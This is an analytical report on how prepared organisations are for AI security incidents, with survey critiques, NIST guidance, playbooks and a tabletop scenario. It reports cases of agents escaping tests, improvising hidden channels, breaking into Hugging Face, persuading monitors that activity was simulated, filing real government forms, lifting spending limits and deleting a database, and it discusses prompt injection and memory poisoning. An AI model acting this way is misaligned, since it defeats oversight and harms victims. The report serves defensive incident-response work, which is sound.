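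Security chiefs assessing their own organisations may have reason to sound worried if they want a larger budget, or to call the response plan comprehensive if they wrote it. SANS also asked a separate group of 57 senior leaders whether they had a formal AI risk programme, and 50% said they did, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley treats this as a real difference in perception. That is plausible, but the margin of error for 57 people is about 13 points either way, and the leaders may not have worked for the same organisations as the practitioners.

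The samples also leave out many organisations. Everyone in the SANS survey worked somewhere that was using AI or planning to, so its figures can't be generalised to all organisations. The companies in Trellix's sample all had more than 1,000 employees. A small water utility with one person on call would not have qualified, so the results are of little use for judging its readiness.

In Fastly's survey, incidents cost 135% more at organisations that had put AI into their core processes than at other organisations, and recovery took 80 days longer. The survey's methods can't show whether AI made the incidents worse. If large companies adopt AI sooner and also have more systems to repair, the same difference would appear even without any effect from AI.

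### How the figures change on the way to a headline

Secondhand accounts of these numbers often misstate what respondents said. Intelligibberish's *56% of Security Pros Can't Kill Their AI Systems* (2026) changes ISACA's "don't know how quickly" to "can't". The subtitle of BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* claims that most firms lack shutdown response plans, which the poll doesn't show. In the poll, 12% had a regularly tested process and 39% didn't know, so at most 49% could have said they had none, and some of those would have had a process they rarely tested.

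The headline about Darktrace's survey, that 77% of security teams say they are unprepared for AI agent attacks, is less accurate. In the article beneath it, 77% is the share of respondents who have added generative AI to their security tools. 76% are concerned about the risks of AI agents, and 46% feel unprepared for AI-driven attacks in general, which include phishing.

Sygnia's 73% has a similar problem. The question was whether the organisation would be *fully* ready, so a company that was nearly ready would count among the 73%. Sygnia's *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack* (2026) omits this qualification from its title, though Cyber Daily's *Majority of CISOs not ready for the next big cyber attack* (2026) includes it in the first sentence. The figure is also not specific to AI, so quoting it as the share of organisations unready for attacks by or on AI agents is a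 misuse.

Careful organisations also overstate their results. ISACA suggests that at most European organisations a compromised AI system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, because only 21% of respondents said they could stop one within that time. But most of the others said they didn't know. The SANS report states in large type that adversarial AI is "already inside 78% of organizations", but respondents had reported seeing attacks, including suspected ones, and many of those attacks may not have got into the organisations' systems.

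### Where independent results agree

Four organisations with different products and samples each found that a little over a third of respondents reported formal preparation for AI risks. SANS found that 36% had a risk programme, Darktrace that 37% had a secure deployment policy, ISACA's Pulse Poll that 38% had a comprehensive AI policy, and Cohesity that 39% had response plans covering attacks on AI. The questions differ, so the figures are close partly by coincidence. The surveys are still fairly strong evidence that only a minority of organisations have formally prepared, especially as respondents had some incentive to overstate their preparation.

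The surveys disagree about whether organisations are catching up or falling further behind, so someone could support either claim by citing only one of them. ISACA's figure rose from 28% in 2025, Darktrace's fell from 45%, and SANS's barely moved from 35%.

The surveys also repeatedly find that organisations lack visibility into their use of AI. In the Trellix survey, 63% of security chiefs said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools. In the SANS survey, 63% of practitioners named a lack of visibility into where AI models are used and what they expose as a governance challenge. In Check Point's survey, 24% couldn't say whether they had suffered an incident, which also suggests poor visibility. All three sponsors or their partners sell security products, but the finding also fits the cases in which operators learned what their agents had done only weeks or months later.

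The finding that most organisations have never rehearsed an AI incident has less support than its prominence suggests, because only ISACA asked about it. However, this factual question is easier to answer accurately than one about confidence, and the majority is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

### Performance in a real AI incident

None of these surveys measured how well a team handled an actual AI incident. A useful study would start from the first hostile instruction or unauthorised action and record how long the team took to notice, whether it found the cause, how long the system stayed dangerous and whether the same attack still worked after the repair.

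For *Relentless Defense* (2026), Cisco, which sells networking and security products, asked 8,000 security practitioners about their last incident. Six in ten said the biggest improvement would have come from fixing something in their organisation, such as disconnected teams or fragmented data. Fastly's respondents reported that 66% of their organisations had suffered a repeat within three months of an incident. Neither result separates out incidents that involved AI.

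Verizon's annual report on data breaches uses incident records instead of opinions, and the 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to November 2025. According to IT Brew, the report found that 67% of users reach AI services from work devices through accounts their employer doesn't control. This is better evidence of exposure than any of the opinion polls, but it doesn't show what happens when a security team has to respond.

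The best response times on record come from the AI developers and testers whose agents escaped in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its runs within an hour of an alert, while OpenAI took more than a week to link its agents to the incident at Hugging Face. These organisations had detailed logs and leading AI specialists. Organisations without them would probably do worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

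Estimates such as Trellix's seven hours to detect an incident have another weakness, which is that a company can average only the incidents it has found. If a surveyor had phoned the retailer on Friday 20 March, the head of security could have said in good faith that nobody had ever attacked its assistant, even though the assistant had been sending customers' details to a criminal for more than two weeks.

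## Why are security teams unprepared, and how much of the problem is new?

On 14 May 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups to discuss how to manage AI incidents. Raunak and Cihon opened the workshop by asking whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from other incidents, and specialists still disagree about both questions.

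NIST announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers gaps in preparedness and response, monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. It also proposes future work. NIST plans to update its incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, and to explore new resources for companies that develop models. The report collects participants' views and isn't an audit, so it is better evidence of what professionals find difficult than of which difficulty does the most damage.

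Two months after the workshop, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) set out an agenda for the whole field, based on the views of more than 20 experts. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities, apparently because the experts saw better playbooks as a cheap improvement that met a less serious need.

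### No agreed definition

A team that hasn't defined an AI incident can't write criteria for declaring one. Analysts then close odd events as bugs or complaints, nobody counts them, and managers see little reason to pay for training.

*Preparing IR for AI Incidents* (Johansen, 2026) gives two possible definitions of an AI incident. One, from OWASP, covers any AI behaviour that leads to unintended, harmful or riskier outcomes. The other requires a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the furniture retailer's agent used its normal purchasing account to order 500 sofas that nobody wanted, the order would count as an incident under the first definition but probably not under the second.

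The confusion extends to reporting. NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who still didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

The lack of a shared definition explains why incident statistics are hard to compare. It is a weaker explanation for why a company has no criteria at all, because the retailer could write its own now without waiting for governments to agree.

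### No list of AI systems and agents

An agent usually needs several non-human identities, which are the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses to log in. The retailer's assistant might have an account for the order database, a key for the model supplier and a token for the mailbox. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers respond to security incidents, reports in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) that these identities never appear in the inventories that responders use. When an attacker takes one over, the team can't tell what it gives access to, how it normally behaves or what will stop working if they revoke it.

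Other systems are missing because the security team doesn't know they exist. Rao and colleagues found that staff with an approved AI tool may still use a personal account for some questions. Johansen adds that teams can now set up agents very quickly, and that nobody can plan for an incident without some idea of where it might start.

This cause has fairly strong support. Saul's account comes from helping with real incidents, though it gives no numbers and covers only AWS customers. It is also consistent with the surveys in which security staff complained that they couldn't see how their organisations used AI.

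### Logs that don't exist or belong to someone else

James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, said in NIST's workshop programme (*Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*) that AI infrastructure is short-lived and often unlogged. If a company rents a server for ten minutes to run an agent, the records can disappear when the server shuts down.

Even when the logs exist, they may be split among several companies. The retailer's mail server records which emails the assistant sent, but the assistant's vendor may hold the conversations and the memory, and the model's developer may have the only copy of the full prompt. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. Privacy law or a promise to a business customer may prevent one company from sharing its part with another.

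A small company is more likely to lack logs because nobody asked for them before they were needed than because storage costs too much. The retailer, for example, could keep six months of its assistant's records on a laptop. Evidence that a team didn't collect before an incident "does not exist", as Saul puts it.

### Nobody knows who decides

On a Sunday evening, the retailer's security analyst can revoke the assistant's credentials but may not know what else depends on them. A data scientist knows which version of the model to restore. However, according to Saul's abstract in NIST's programme, the data scientist may never have taken part in an incident response. The lawyers decide whom to notify, and the supplier controls the model.

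Security teams without a plan have to improvise. Saul has seen customers corrupt data by stopping an agent mid-task, and break other services by going back to an older model. In some cases the response did more damage than the attacker, because nobody had worked out which parts of the business relied on which component.

Gekker and colleagues explain that one company often can't handle the whole response, because the deployer and the provider can't do each other's part. The deployer may need to switch off an application, while the provider may need to revoke access, pause further training or restore an earlier version of the model.

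*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case at an electricity grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant reads, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action. A staff member under time pressure accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. The grid operator sees the effects on its network, but the fault may be in the vendor's product, and unclear responsibility delays the diagnosis.

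Two sources suggest that security teams are unprepared partly because responsibilities are unclear. IR 8621 lists responsibilities as a subject for future work, and half of the AI-adopting organisations in Fastly's survey reported confusion over who handles incident response.

### Few people know both fields

A security analyst who has never worked with language models may see a valid login and conclude that nothing is wrong, when a data scientist might have quickly found the poisoned note. But the data scientist may then delete the note, destroying evidence that the analyst would have known to copy.

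According to Gekker and colleagues, people with expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity are scarce, and much of the critical knowledge is inside a few leading AI companies. Rao and colleagues list hiring and training AI experts among the barriers to monitoring. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also identifies an AI skills gap in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), though mainly as an obstacle to using AI for defence.

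More expertise would help most organisations, but it doesn't guarantee a good response. OpenAI, which had experts in both fields, was still slow to link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Few documented attacks to learn from

Security teams learn a lot from other people's incidents. A detailed account of a ransomware attack shows them what to look for and which backups failed. Accounts of AI incidents tend to be less useful. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) compares them with cybersecurity records, where reporting rules help produce first-hand, validated data and teams share a standard vocabulary. AI incident records often depend on second-hand accounts and leave out basic facts about the system.

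AI failures are also harder to generalise from. Turri points out that they depend heavily on the data, the components and where an organisation uses the system. A retailer that reads about a poisoned medical AI assistant still has to work out whether its own assistant stores notes in the same way.

Some of the experience that security teams lack exists but isn't public. AWS and CrowdStrike see incidents at many customers, while each customer sees only its own. Gekker and colleagues warn that when one organisation discovers a failure, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. A team writing a playbook for memory poisoning may therefore have to rely on research papers and invented cases.

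### Overstretched teams

Preparing for AI incidents takes time that many security teams don't have. Thapa and colleagues list workforce limits among the factors that weaken incident response at critical infrastructure operators. These organisations often can't take systems offline and have few chances to test, so even a well-staffed team may struggle to rehearse.

Understaffing may matter less than managers assume, though. Saul found that the teams that responded fastest to incidents involving AI had prepared better but had no more tools or people than other teams. This is one supplier's impression, unsupported by figures, and preparation also takes staff time. Still, it suggests that hiring more analysts could leave a company just as unprepared if they have neither the logs nor the authority to switch systems off.

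### Which incidents fall outside existing frameworks?

Gekker and colleagues separate incidents that established practices already cover, such as data leaks and privacy breaches, from four kinds that fall "largely outside existing frameworks":

- attacks on a model's integrity, such as poisoned training data
- model theft
- adversarial input manipulation, which includes prompt injection
- misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions

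They argue that teams lack clear ways to detect these incidents, identify who or what caused them, and repair the damage.

Model theft is the least convincing example of a new problem, because an ordinary data-theft playbook already covers an intruder who copies a model's files. The case for calling it new is stronger when a competitor imitates a model by querying it.

The list is also the judgement of the specialists who wrote that chapter. The wider group of experts voted on which subjects deserved priority, not on which incidents existing frameworks miss. Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could benefit if organisations follow the recommendations. The three disclosed this, and RAND, a research institute that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

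### The case for using one playbook

Sceptics can accept every cause above and still deny that AI needs its own kind of incident response, because missing inventories, incomplete logs and confusion over authority are old problems. Companies have been losing track of servers and forgetting to turn on logging for decades.

Many AI incidents are also failures of access control. The retailer's refund agent could lift its own spending limit only because somebody had left an administrator's password in a shared file. Replit's agent could delete Jason Lemkin's live database because it had permission to change it. Johansen mentions about 3,000 exposed Google Cloud keys that let outsiders run AI models at the owners' expense. A team that learns an outsider has such a key revokes it, as it would a stolen password. These organisations could have prevented the damage without understanding how language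 models behave.

Attackers also still prefer ordinary methods. CISA reached a similar conclusion about AI-driven intrusions in November, and GAO finds that AI mainly magnifies traditional attacks. In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Johansen describes what appears to be the same campaign, which compromised more than 600 firewalls in about five weeks. Multi-factor authentication has been a standard precaution for many years and would probably have stopped most of it. Time spent on exotic attacks leaves companies less time to fix these basic login weaknesses.

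Separate playbooks could make responses worse, because an analyst often doesn't know at first whether AI is involved. On 23 March the retailer had only a customer's complaint about a fee. If the team had one playbook for AI incidents and another for data breaches, it would have to start by choosing between them with almost no information. The AI label can also distort priorities. Johansen recommends giving the highest severity to any incident in which an attacker uses weaponised AI. Taken literally, that rule could put a clumsy AI-written phishing email ahead of a human intruder in the payroll system.

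Practice time is limited too. Suppose the retailer handles 20 ordinary incidents a year and one attack on its assistant. If a day of ordinary practice shortens each of those 20 incidents by an hour, it saves 20 hours a year. A day of AI practice would have to shorten the one AI incident by more than 20 hours to save more time.

In an abstract in NIST's programme, Saul argues that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle applied to new assets, people and kinds of failure. Johansen similarly regards existing incident response as a solid foundation and notes that security teams have already adapted to worms, state-backed hackers and ransomware.

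### What access control leaves unsolved

Critics of this view usually accept most of it. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity, also in NIST's programme, argues that AI doesn't need a completely new approach to incident response, but that the ordinary cycle "cracks" in four places. Signs of trouble may appear in the model's reasoning rather than in network traffic. Containment has to limit what an agent is authorised to do, because isolating part of the network may not help. Recovery has to produce evidence for governance as well as a repaired system. Forensics fails unless the organisation recorded enough data beforehand to reproduce the agent's behaviour.

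Two of these points are less new than they sound, because security teams already limit what a suspicious account can do, and banks and hospitals already have to document their recovery for regulators. The points about detection and forensics are stronger, and the attack on the retailer's assistant illustrates both.

Access control can only reduce the damage, because an agent needs some access to be useful. Stricter permissions could have stopped the retailer's assistant from leaking order details, but not from repeating the false fee.

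Control incidents are the best evidence that something is new. In June, OpenAI's responders correctly identified the source of the suspicious scanning but still reached the wrong conclusion. The case also partly supports the sceptics, because what one team knew about the agents' message board never reached the leaders of a later response, which can happen in any organisation, with or without AI. In their guidance on agents, NIST, NSA and CISA build on existing cybersecurity practice but attribute the new considerations mainly to agents' autonomy and hacking ability.

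The argument about attackers' preferences is sound for now, but it concerns how often attacks happen, not how much harm each one does. The retailer's assistant misled customers for about three weeks. If practice had helped staff notice the attack just two days earlier, it would have saved 48 hours, more than the 20 hours in the sceptics' calculation. Nobody has reliable figures for either side of that comparison. Attackers' preferences can also change as more companies connect agents to valuable data. An attacker could have exploited ShareLeak without an account.

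### Which view fits which incident?

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Saul wrote that each phase of the incident response cycle "requires rethinking" when the target is an AI system, which is compatible with Lambros's wish to keep the cycle. Their useful disagreement is about how much of a particular response has to change.

| Incident | Which view explains it better | Why |
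|---|---|---|
| Intrusion carried out with AI agents | One playbook | The team still disables accounts and fixes weaknesses, but has less time |
| Fraud with deepfakes | One playbook | The bank, the police and a call to a known number still help |
| Stolen key for an AI service | One playbook | The team revokes and replaces the key |
| Theft of a model's files | One playbook | The intruder copies data from a server |
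| Confidential data pasted into a chatbot | Mostly one playbook | It is an ordinary leak, though the supplier may hold the records |
| Prompt injection that leaks data | Both | Permissions limit the damage, but detection and the search for a cause need AI-specific logs |
| Model copied through repeated questions | Mostly AI-specific steps | Only the pattern of use may reveal the copying |
| Memory poisoning | AI-specific steps | Someone has to find false content and everything derived from it |
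| Poisoned training data | AI-specific steps | The team may have to restore or retrain the model |
| Control incident | AI-specific steps for detection and cause, one playbook for stopping it | No attacker exists, but revoking access still works |

The rows near the top probably cover most of the incidents an ordinary company will face. A company with no agents and little custom AI can reasonably focus on those rows. A company whose agents handle customer data or payments has more reason to add the steps in the lower rows to its existing playbooks. Gekker and colleagues similarly prefer extending the frameworks that teams use to describe attacks over creating a separate set of categories.

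NIST's early plan for new guidance, which Raunak and Cihon proposed in May, would update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and add separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. This would group a criminal's use of AI to hack a company with hacking by an AI agent that nobody told to hack, although ordinary playbooks handle the criminal's attack much better. Nelson, who helped write the current SP 800-61, asked the workshop which example incidents would justify new guidance. Memory poisoning and control incidents are good candidates because the existing steps for detecting an incident and removing its cause work poorly for them.

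A revised guide may take years to change what teams do. Thirteen years passed between the last two revisions, and NIST's November announcement gives no date for the next one. In May 2026, Saul's abstract still described the four-phase cycle as the NIST framework, a year after the current revision replaced it.

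## What should a prepared organisation have in place, and does it help?

Organisations can prepare before SP 800-61 is revised. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents, grouped into five stages. The last column of the table adds a case from 2026 that shows why each stage matters.

| Stage | Practices | A related case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | (1) Technical controls, (2) readiness of the organisation and its staff | Anthropic and Irregular left tests connected to the internet by mistake |
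| Detect | (3) Monitoring for unexpected activity, (4) testing and protecting the monitors | Some of Anthropic's monitors accepted Claude's argument that everything was simulated |
| Respond | (5) Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence, (6) limiting and shutting down undesired activity | OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June |
| Recover | (7) Checking and strengthening containment before agents restart | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
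| Report | (8) Coordinating with affected parties, (9) notifying government, (10) sharing information publicly | Philadelphia's police heard in October about a false tip from July |

Some of the first practice is ordinary security, such as giving an agent access only to what its task requires. Other parts are specific to agents. Operators should let agents communicate with each other only through intended channels, which might have prevented the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. Operators should also send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, tell agents clearly where the task ends, and expect them to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently.

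The second practice is for operators to set their criteria for control incidents, rehearse their response and work with outside auditors. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended escalation procedures and regular exercises. The October practices cover both recommendations but let each operator choose its own threshold.

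Johnson reports that the agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that this had become normal at frontier companies because their tests produce so much data. The agencies want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Reaching an executive may take an hour, so it would be sensible to let on-call staff stop an agent on their own and require an executive only for the restart.

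The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) mentions unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards in particular. It adds that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents, while the NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt them (press release, 2026).

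The furniture retailer could follow some of this advice, such as limiting the agent's access and building a quick way to stop it. The advice on agents that copy their own model files does not apply, because the retailer's supplier holds those files.

### What about the organisations an agent harms?

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Parnes objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is largely fair, because the practices cover what an agent's operator should do but include no procedure for a company whose systems someone else's agent has entered.

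Two of the practices partly answer the objection. The second includes a channel for outsiders to report a control incident to the operator, and the eighth concerns coordination with affected parties. But a reporting channel helps only victims who know whose agent was involved. Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it, and the open-source maintainer in the British test appeared to be dealing with human strangers. A shared contact point that passed reports to every major developer would help victims like these.

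Coordination depends on the operator noticing the incident and then choosing to tell others. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. Legal duties don't always remove that choice. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report.

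The White House is working on a process for developers to report AI incidents to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. After Anthropic disclosed this, a White House task force said that developers must report incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Federal officials would then learn of an incident, but a breached company would still depend on someone to tell it.

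Victims can prepare for this themselves. A self-check from SANS asks whether an organisation's response plan covers a supplier's internal test that breaches its systems, including whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers. A victim should probably request:

- the times of the agent's first and last actions on its systems
- every credential the agent took or created
- a list of the data it copied, and where that data is now
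- the agent's complete log of those actions
- confirmation that no other agent still has access

A victim with a good security team can still do a lot without the operator's help, as Hugging Face did before it knew who was responsible. The gap in the guidance is more serious for a volunteer maintainer or a small office without such a team.

### A template for a small public body

Most organisations will never train a model, and many have nobody who works on AI security full time. Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) offers state agencies a form with blanks to fill in. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* assigns responsibilities to eight roles and sets a deadline for each step:

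| Deadline | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Tells the AI system's owner, stops the system if possible when it is causing material harm, and preserves evidence |
| 4 hours | Brings the response team together, works out how many people are affected, and contains the incident |
| 24 to 48 hours | Notifies the affected people and the relevant state offices |
| 5 business days | Completes the investigation |
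| 10 business days | Corrects wrong information, reverses decisions where necessary, and fixes the system |
| 20 business days | Reviews the response |

Virginia's template works well when an employee pastes confidential data into a chatbot. A contractor for a New South Wales agency uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, and the agency took almost seven months to tell the public. Under the template, that incident would be critical because it involved at least 100 people, and the agency would have 48 hours to notify them.

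Attacks on approved systems don't fit the severity levels as well. If someone tricked an agency's own assistant into emailing out 500 people's files, the closest description would be unauthorised access to an AI system that holds personal information, which is one level below critical. The leak would be critical only if it also met another criterion, such as a breach of state data law that the agency must report to the attorney general.

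One of the template's examples also conflicts with the template's severity table. In the example, a fraud detector wrongly flags and delays 50 benefit applications, and the template rates this one level below critical. But the table lists seriously inaccurate automated decisions about benefits as critical. The rating matters because only a critical incident brings in the lawyers and the security officer immediately. An agency should settle questions like this when it fills in the form, since the system's owner has only an hour to choose a level during an incident.

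The template doesn't cover an agent's memory, tools or delegation. It does tell staff to remove affected data from the material an AI system searches for answers, which would have helped with the retailer's false warranty note. A small organisation elsewhere could copy the timetable and replace the Virginian offices with its own contacts.

### What a large company needs, and where to start

A large company may have hundreds of agents that share accounts and data, so one form isn't enough. Saul gives such companies four tasks: list the accounts, keys and tokens that each AI system uses; map where the system's data comes from and where it goes; describe how the system fails, including how a compromise might look like normal behaviour; and draw up a decision tree for containment. The decision tree should show what staff can isolate without breaking the live service, and the consequences of doing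 nothing.

Both kinds of organisation can work in the same order.

| Step | Small public body | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | List each AI tool, its owner and the data it can see | Add every agent's credentials, data sources and links to other systems |
| 2. Logging | Ask suppliers what they record and how long they keep it | Store prompts, tool calls and memory changes where the agents can't edit them |
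| 3. Authority to shut down | Name one person and a deputy who may act at any hour | Write a decision tree for each important agent |
| 4. Supplier contacts | Find a number that somebody answers at weekends | Put access to logs and help with investigations into the contract |
| 5. Exercises | Hold a one-hour exercise each year | Rehearse with suppliers, and test a real shutdown |

The inventory comes first because nobody can log or stop an agent they don't know about. Logging is next because an organisation can't later recreate records it didn't keep. Naming someone with the authority to shut a system down takes one email, so it needn't wait for a complete inventory. An early exercise will mostly show that the first four steps are missing, though that may be useful if managers don't yet believe it.

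The CoSAI and OWASP guides give more detail. OWASP wrote its guide for security staff who don't have deep knowledge of generative AI, so it's the easier starting point for a small team.

Organisations also need to know how they will work while an AI system is off. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends writing a short-term containment plan, before deploying any AI system, that describes what to do with it during that time. For example, a benefits office that uses AI to screen 300 applications a day might plan to go back to screening by hand. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day, or about seven full-time employees, so an office with only two people to spare would need a different plan.

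### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an invented incident in stages, and the participants explain what they would do at each one. Someone else takes notes. Nobody touches a live system, so mistakes do little harm. At the end, the group agrees what to fix.

In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play called *HAIWIRE*, in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes situation. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that people are using to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is real. The scenario has no attacker, and participants have to decide what to do about a tool that others may already have relied on.

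An exercise can be realistic without an attacker. In-Q-Tel and BNH.AI analysed 169 incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional. These figures predate modern agents and depend on what journalists chose to cover, so they are a poor guide to current proportions, but they are still a good reason to include some exercises that don't involve hackers.

CISA has used larger exercises to work out how organisations should cooperate. In 2024 it ran two with companies and other government agencies, and the second simulated an attack on an AI system in the financial sector. The lessons went into CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such an exercise tests whether a bank, its supplier and a government agency can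 tell each other what they need to know, which a team can't test by practising alone.

Real incidents are another source of scenarios. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", a role-play that can recreate incidents the company has already had. Organisations with no AI incidents of their own can use another organisation's. For example, a facilitator could present only what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June and ask participants whether they would stop the test.

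### A one-hour scenario

The scenario below uses the retailer's refund agent. The participants are the on-call analyst, an engineer, the head of customer service and a lawyer. The facilitator plays everyone else.

| Minutes | What the facilitator reveals | What the team has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | It is 6 p.m. on a Sunday, and everyone is at home | Who plays which role |
| 5–17 | Someone has used an administrator's login to lift the refund limit, and the login came from the refund agent | Is this an incident, and who needs to know? |
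| 17–29 | The agent has queued £9,000 in refunds and is still working, with 400 customers waiting | Who may stop it, what should they switch off, and what should they copy first? |
| 29–41 | A customer's hidden text asked for a large refund but didn't mention the login, and the supplier's helpline is closed | Is this an attack, a control incident or both? |
| 41–50 | A courier company phones to say that the agent has been logging in to its systems | Who talks to the courier, and which authorities have to be told? |
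| 50–60 | Nothing more | What will the team fix, who will do it, and by when? |

When deciding what to switch off, the team can easily make the mistake of disabling only the administrator's login, which lets the agent keep issuing refunds through its own account. The question at 29 minutes has no clear answer, and a good team will keep the agent switched off while it discusses the classification. The courier's call puts the retailer in the position OpenAI was in with Hugging Face, because the retailer's agent has caused trouble for someone else.

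The facilitator should use the organisation's real resources. If the team asks for a log that the retailer doesn't keep, the facilitator should say it doesn't exist. If someone says they would phone the supplier, they should look up the number and dial it.

The note-taker can measure:

- minutes until the team declares an incident
- minutes until someone with authority orders a shutdown
- how many of the agent's credentials the team names, compared with the true number
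- how many questions the team can't answer because of missing logs
- whether anyone proposes deleting evidence before copying it

If the agent has five credentials and the team lists only three, the other two would still work after the team thought it had stopped the agent. The next exercise should use a different scenario, because a team that responds faster to the same one may only be remembering it.

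Later exercises can be harder. A consultant writing in Security Magazine takes away a client's email, chat and status page early in an exercise and says that most organisations then "completely fall apart". SANS suggests rehearsing two or more severe incidents in the same week.

Discussion alone can't show whether the controls work. A participant can simply say "revoke the key", but the engineer may need an hour to find every place that uses it. The retailer should therefore also time a real shutdown on a copy of the system.

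### Has anyone shown that preparation works?

An organisation can complete all these steps and still respond badly. Kathy Hsu points out in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a completed assessment can't show whether defences and response procedures will work together.

The most direct test of an AI playbook so far is Tuscano and Pagna Disso's 2026 study in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*. They developed GenAI-IRF, a framework for responding to generative AI incidents. It sorts them into six recurring types and provides a structured playbook that follows existing standards, including the current SP 800-61. They evaluated it with simulated incidents and reviews by AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies.

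In the study, reviewers agreed closely in their ratings (kappa 0.88) and found the framework easy to use, scoring it 86.4 on the System Usability Scale. Incidents also took less time to resolve with the framework than with baseline procedures.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers sorted incidents into six equally common types by guessing, they would agree one time in six. A kappa of 0.88 would then correspond to agreement in about 90% of cases. That is high, but two analysts could still agree on a wrong answer, such as that the retailer's assistant had invented the £45 fee.

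The usability scale has ten statements, such as whether a person found a system easy to use. Each answer earns up to four points, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score out of 100. The framework's score of 86.4, an average of about 3.5 points per statement, is well above the typical score of about 68 for other products. Staff may ignore a playbook they find confusing, so it matters that reviewers liked the framework, but the score doesn't measure whether they would find a poisoned memory with it.

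The shorter resolution time is the most relevant result, but a simulated incident is easier to handle than a real one in several ways. Participants usually know that an incident has happened, whereas the retailer took three weeks to notice its own. A framework's developers may also choose scenarios that fit its categories. A simulated supplier answers when the script requires it, and a simulated attacker may not try again after the repair. Speed can also be misleading, since deleting the false warranty note without looking for copies would close the case sooner.

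A stronger study would randomly give the playbook to some security teams and not to others, then have testers attack a copy of each team's AI system without warning. If 40% of teams without the playbook found the cause, compared with 70% of teams with it, the study would need roughly 40 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting 80 organisations willing to be attacked without warning would be difficult and expensive.

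Some steps are worth taking without such a trial. Analysts need a list of keys to be able to revoke them, and recording the name and phone number of the person who can shut down an agent costs almost nothing. The lack of evidence matters more to a large company deciding whether to pay for a separate AI response team, because it could spend the money on better logs or another analyst instead.
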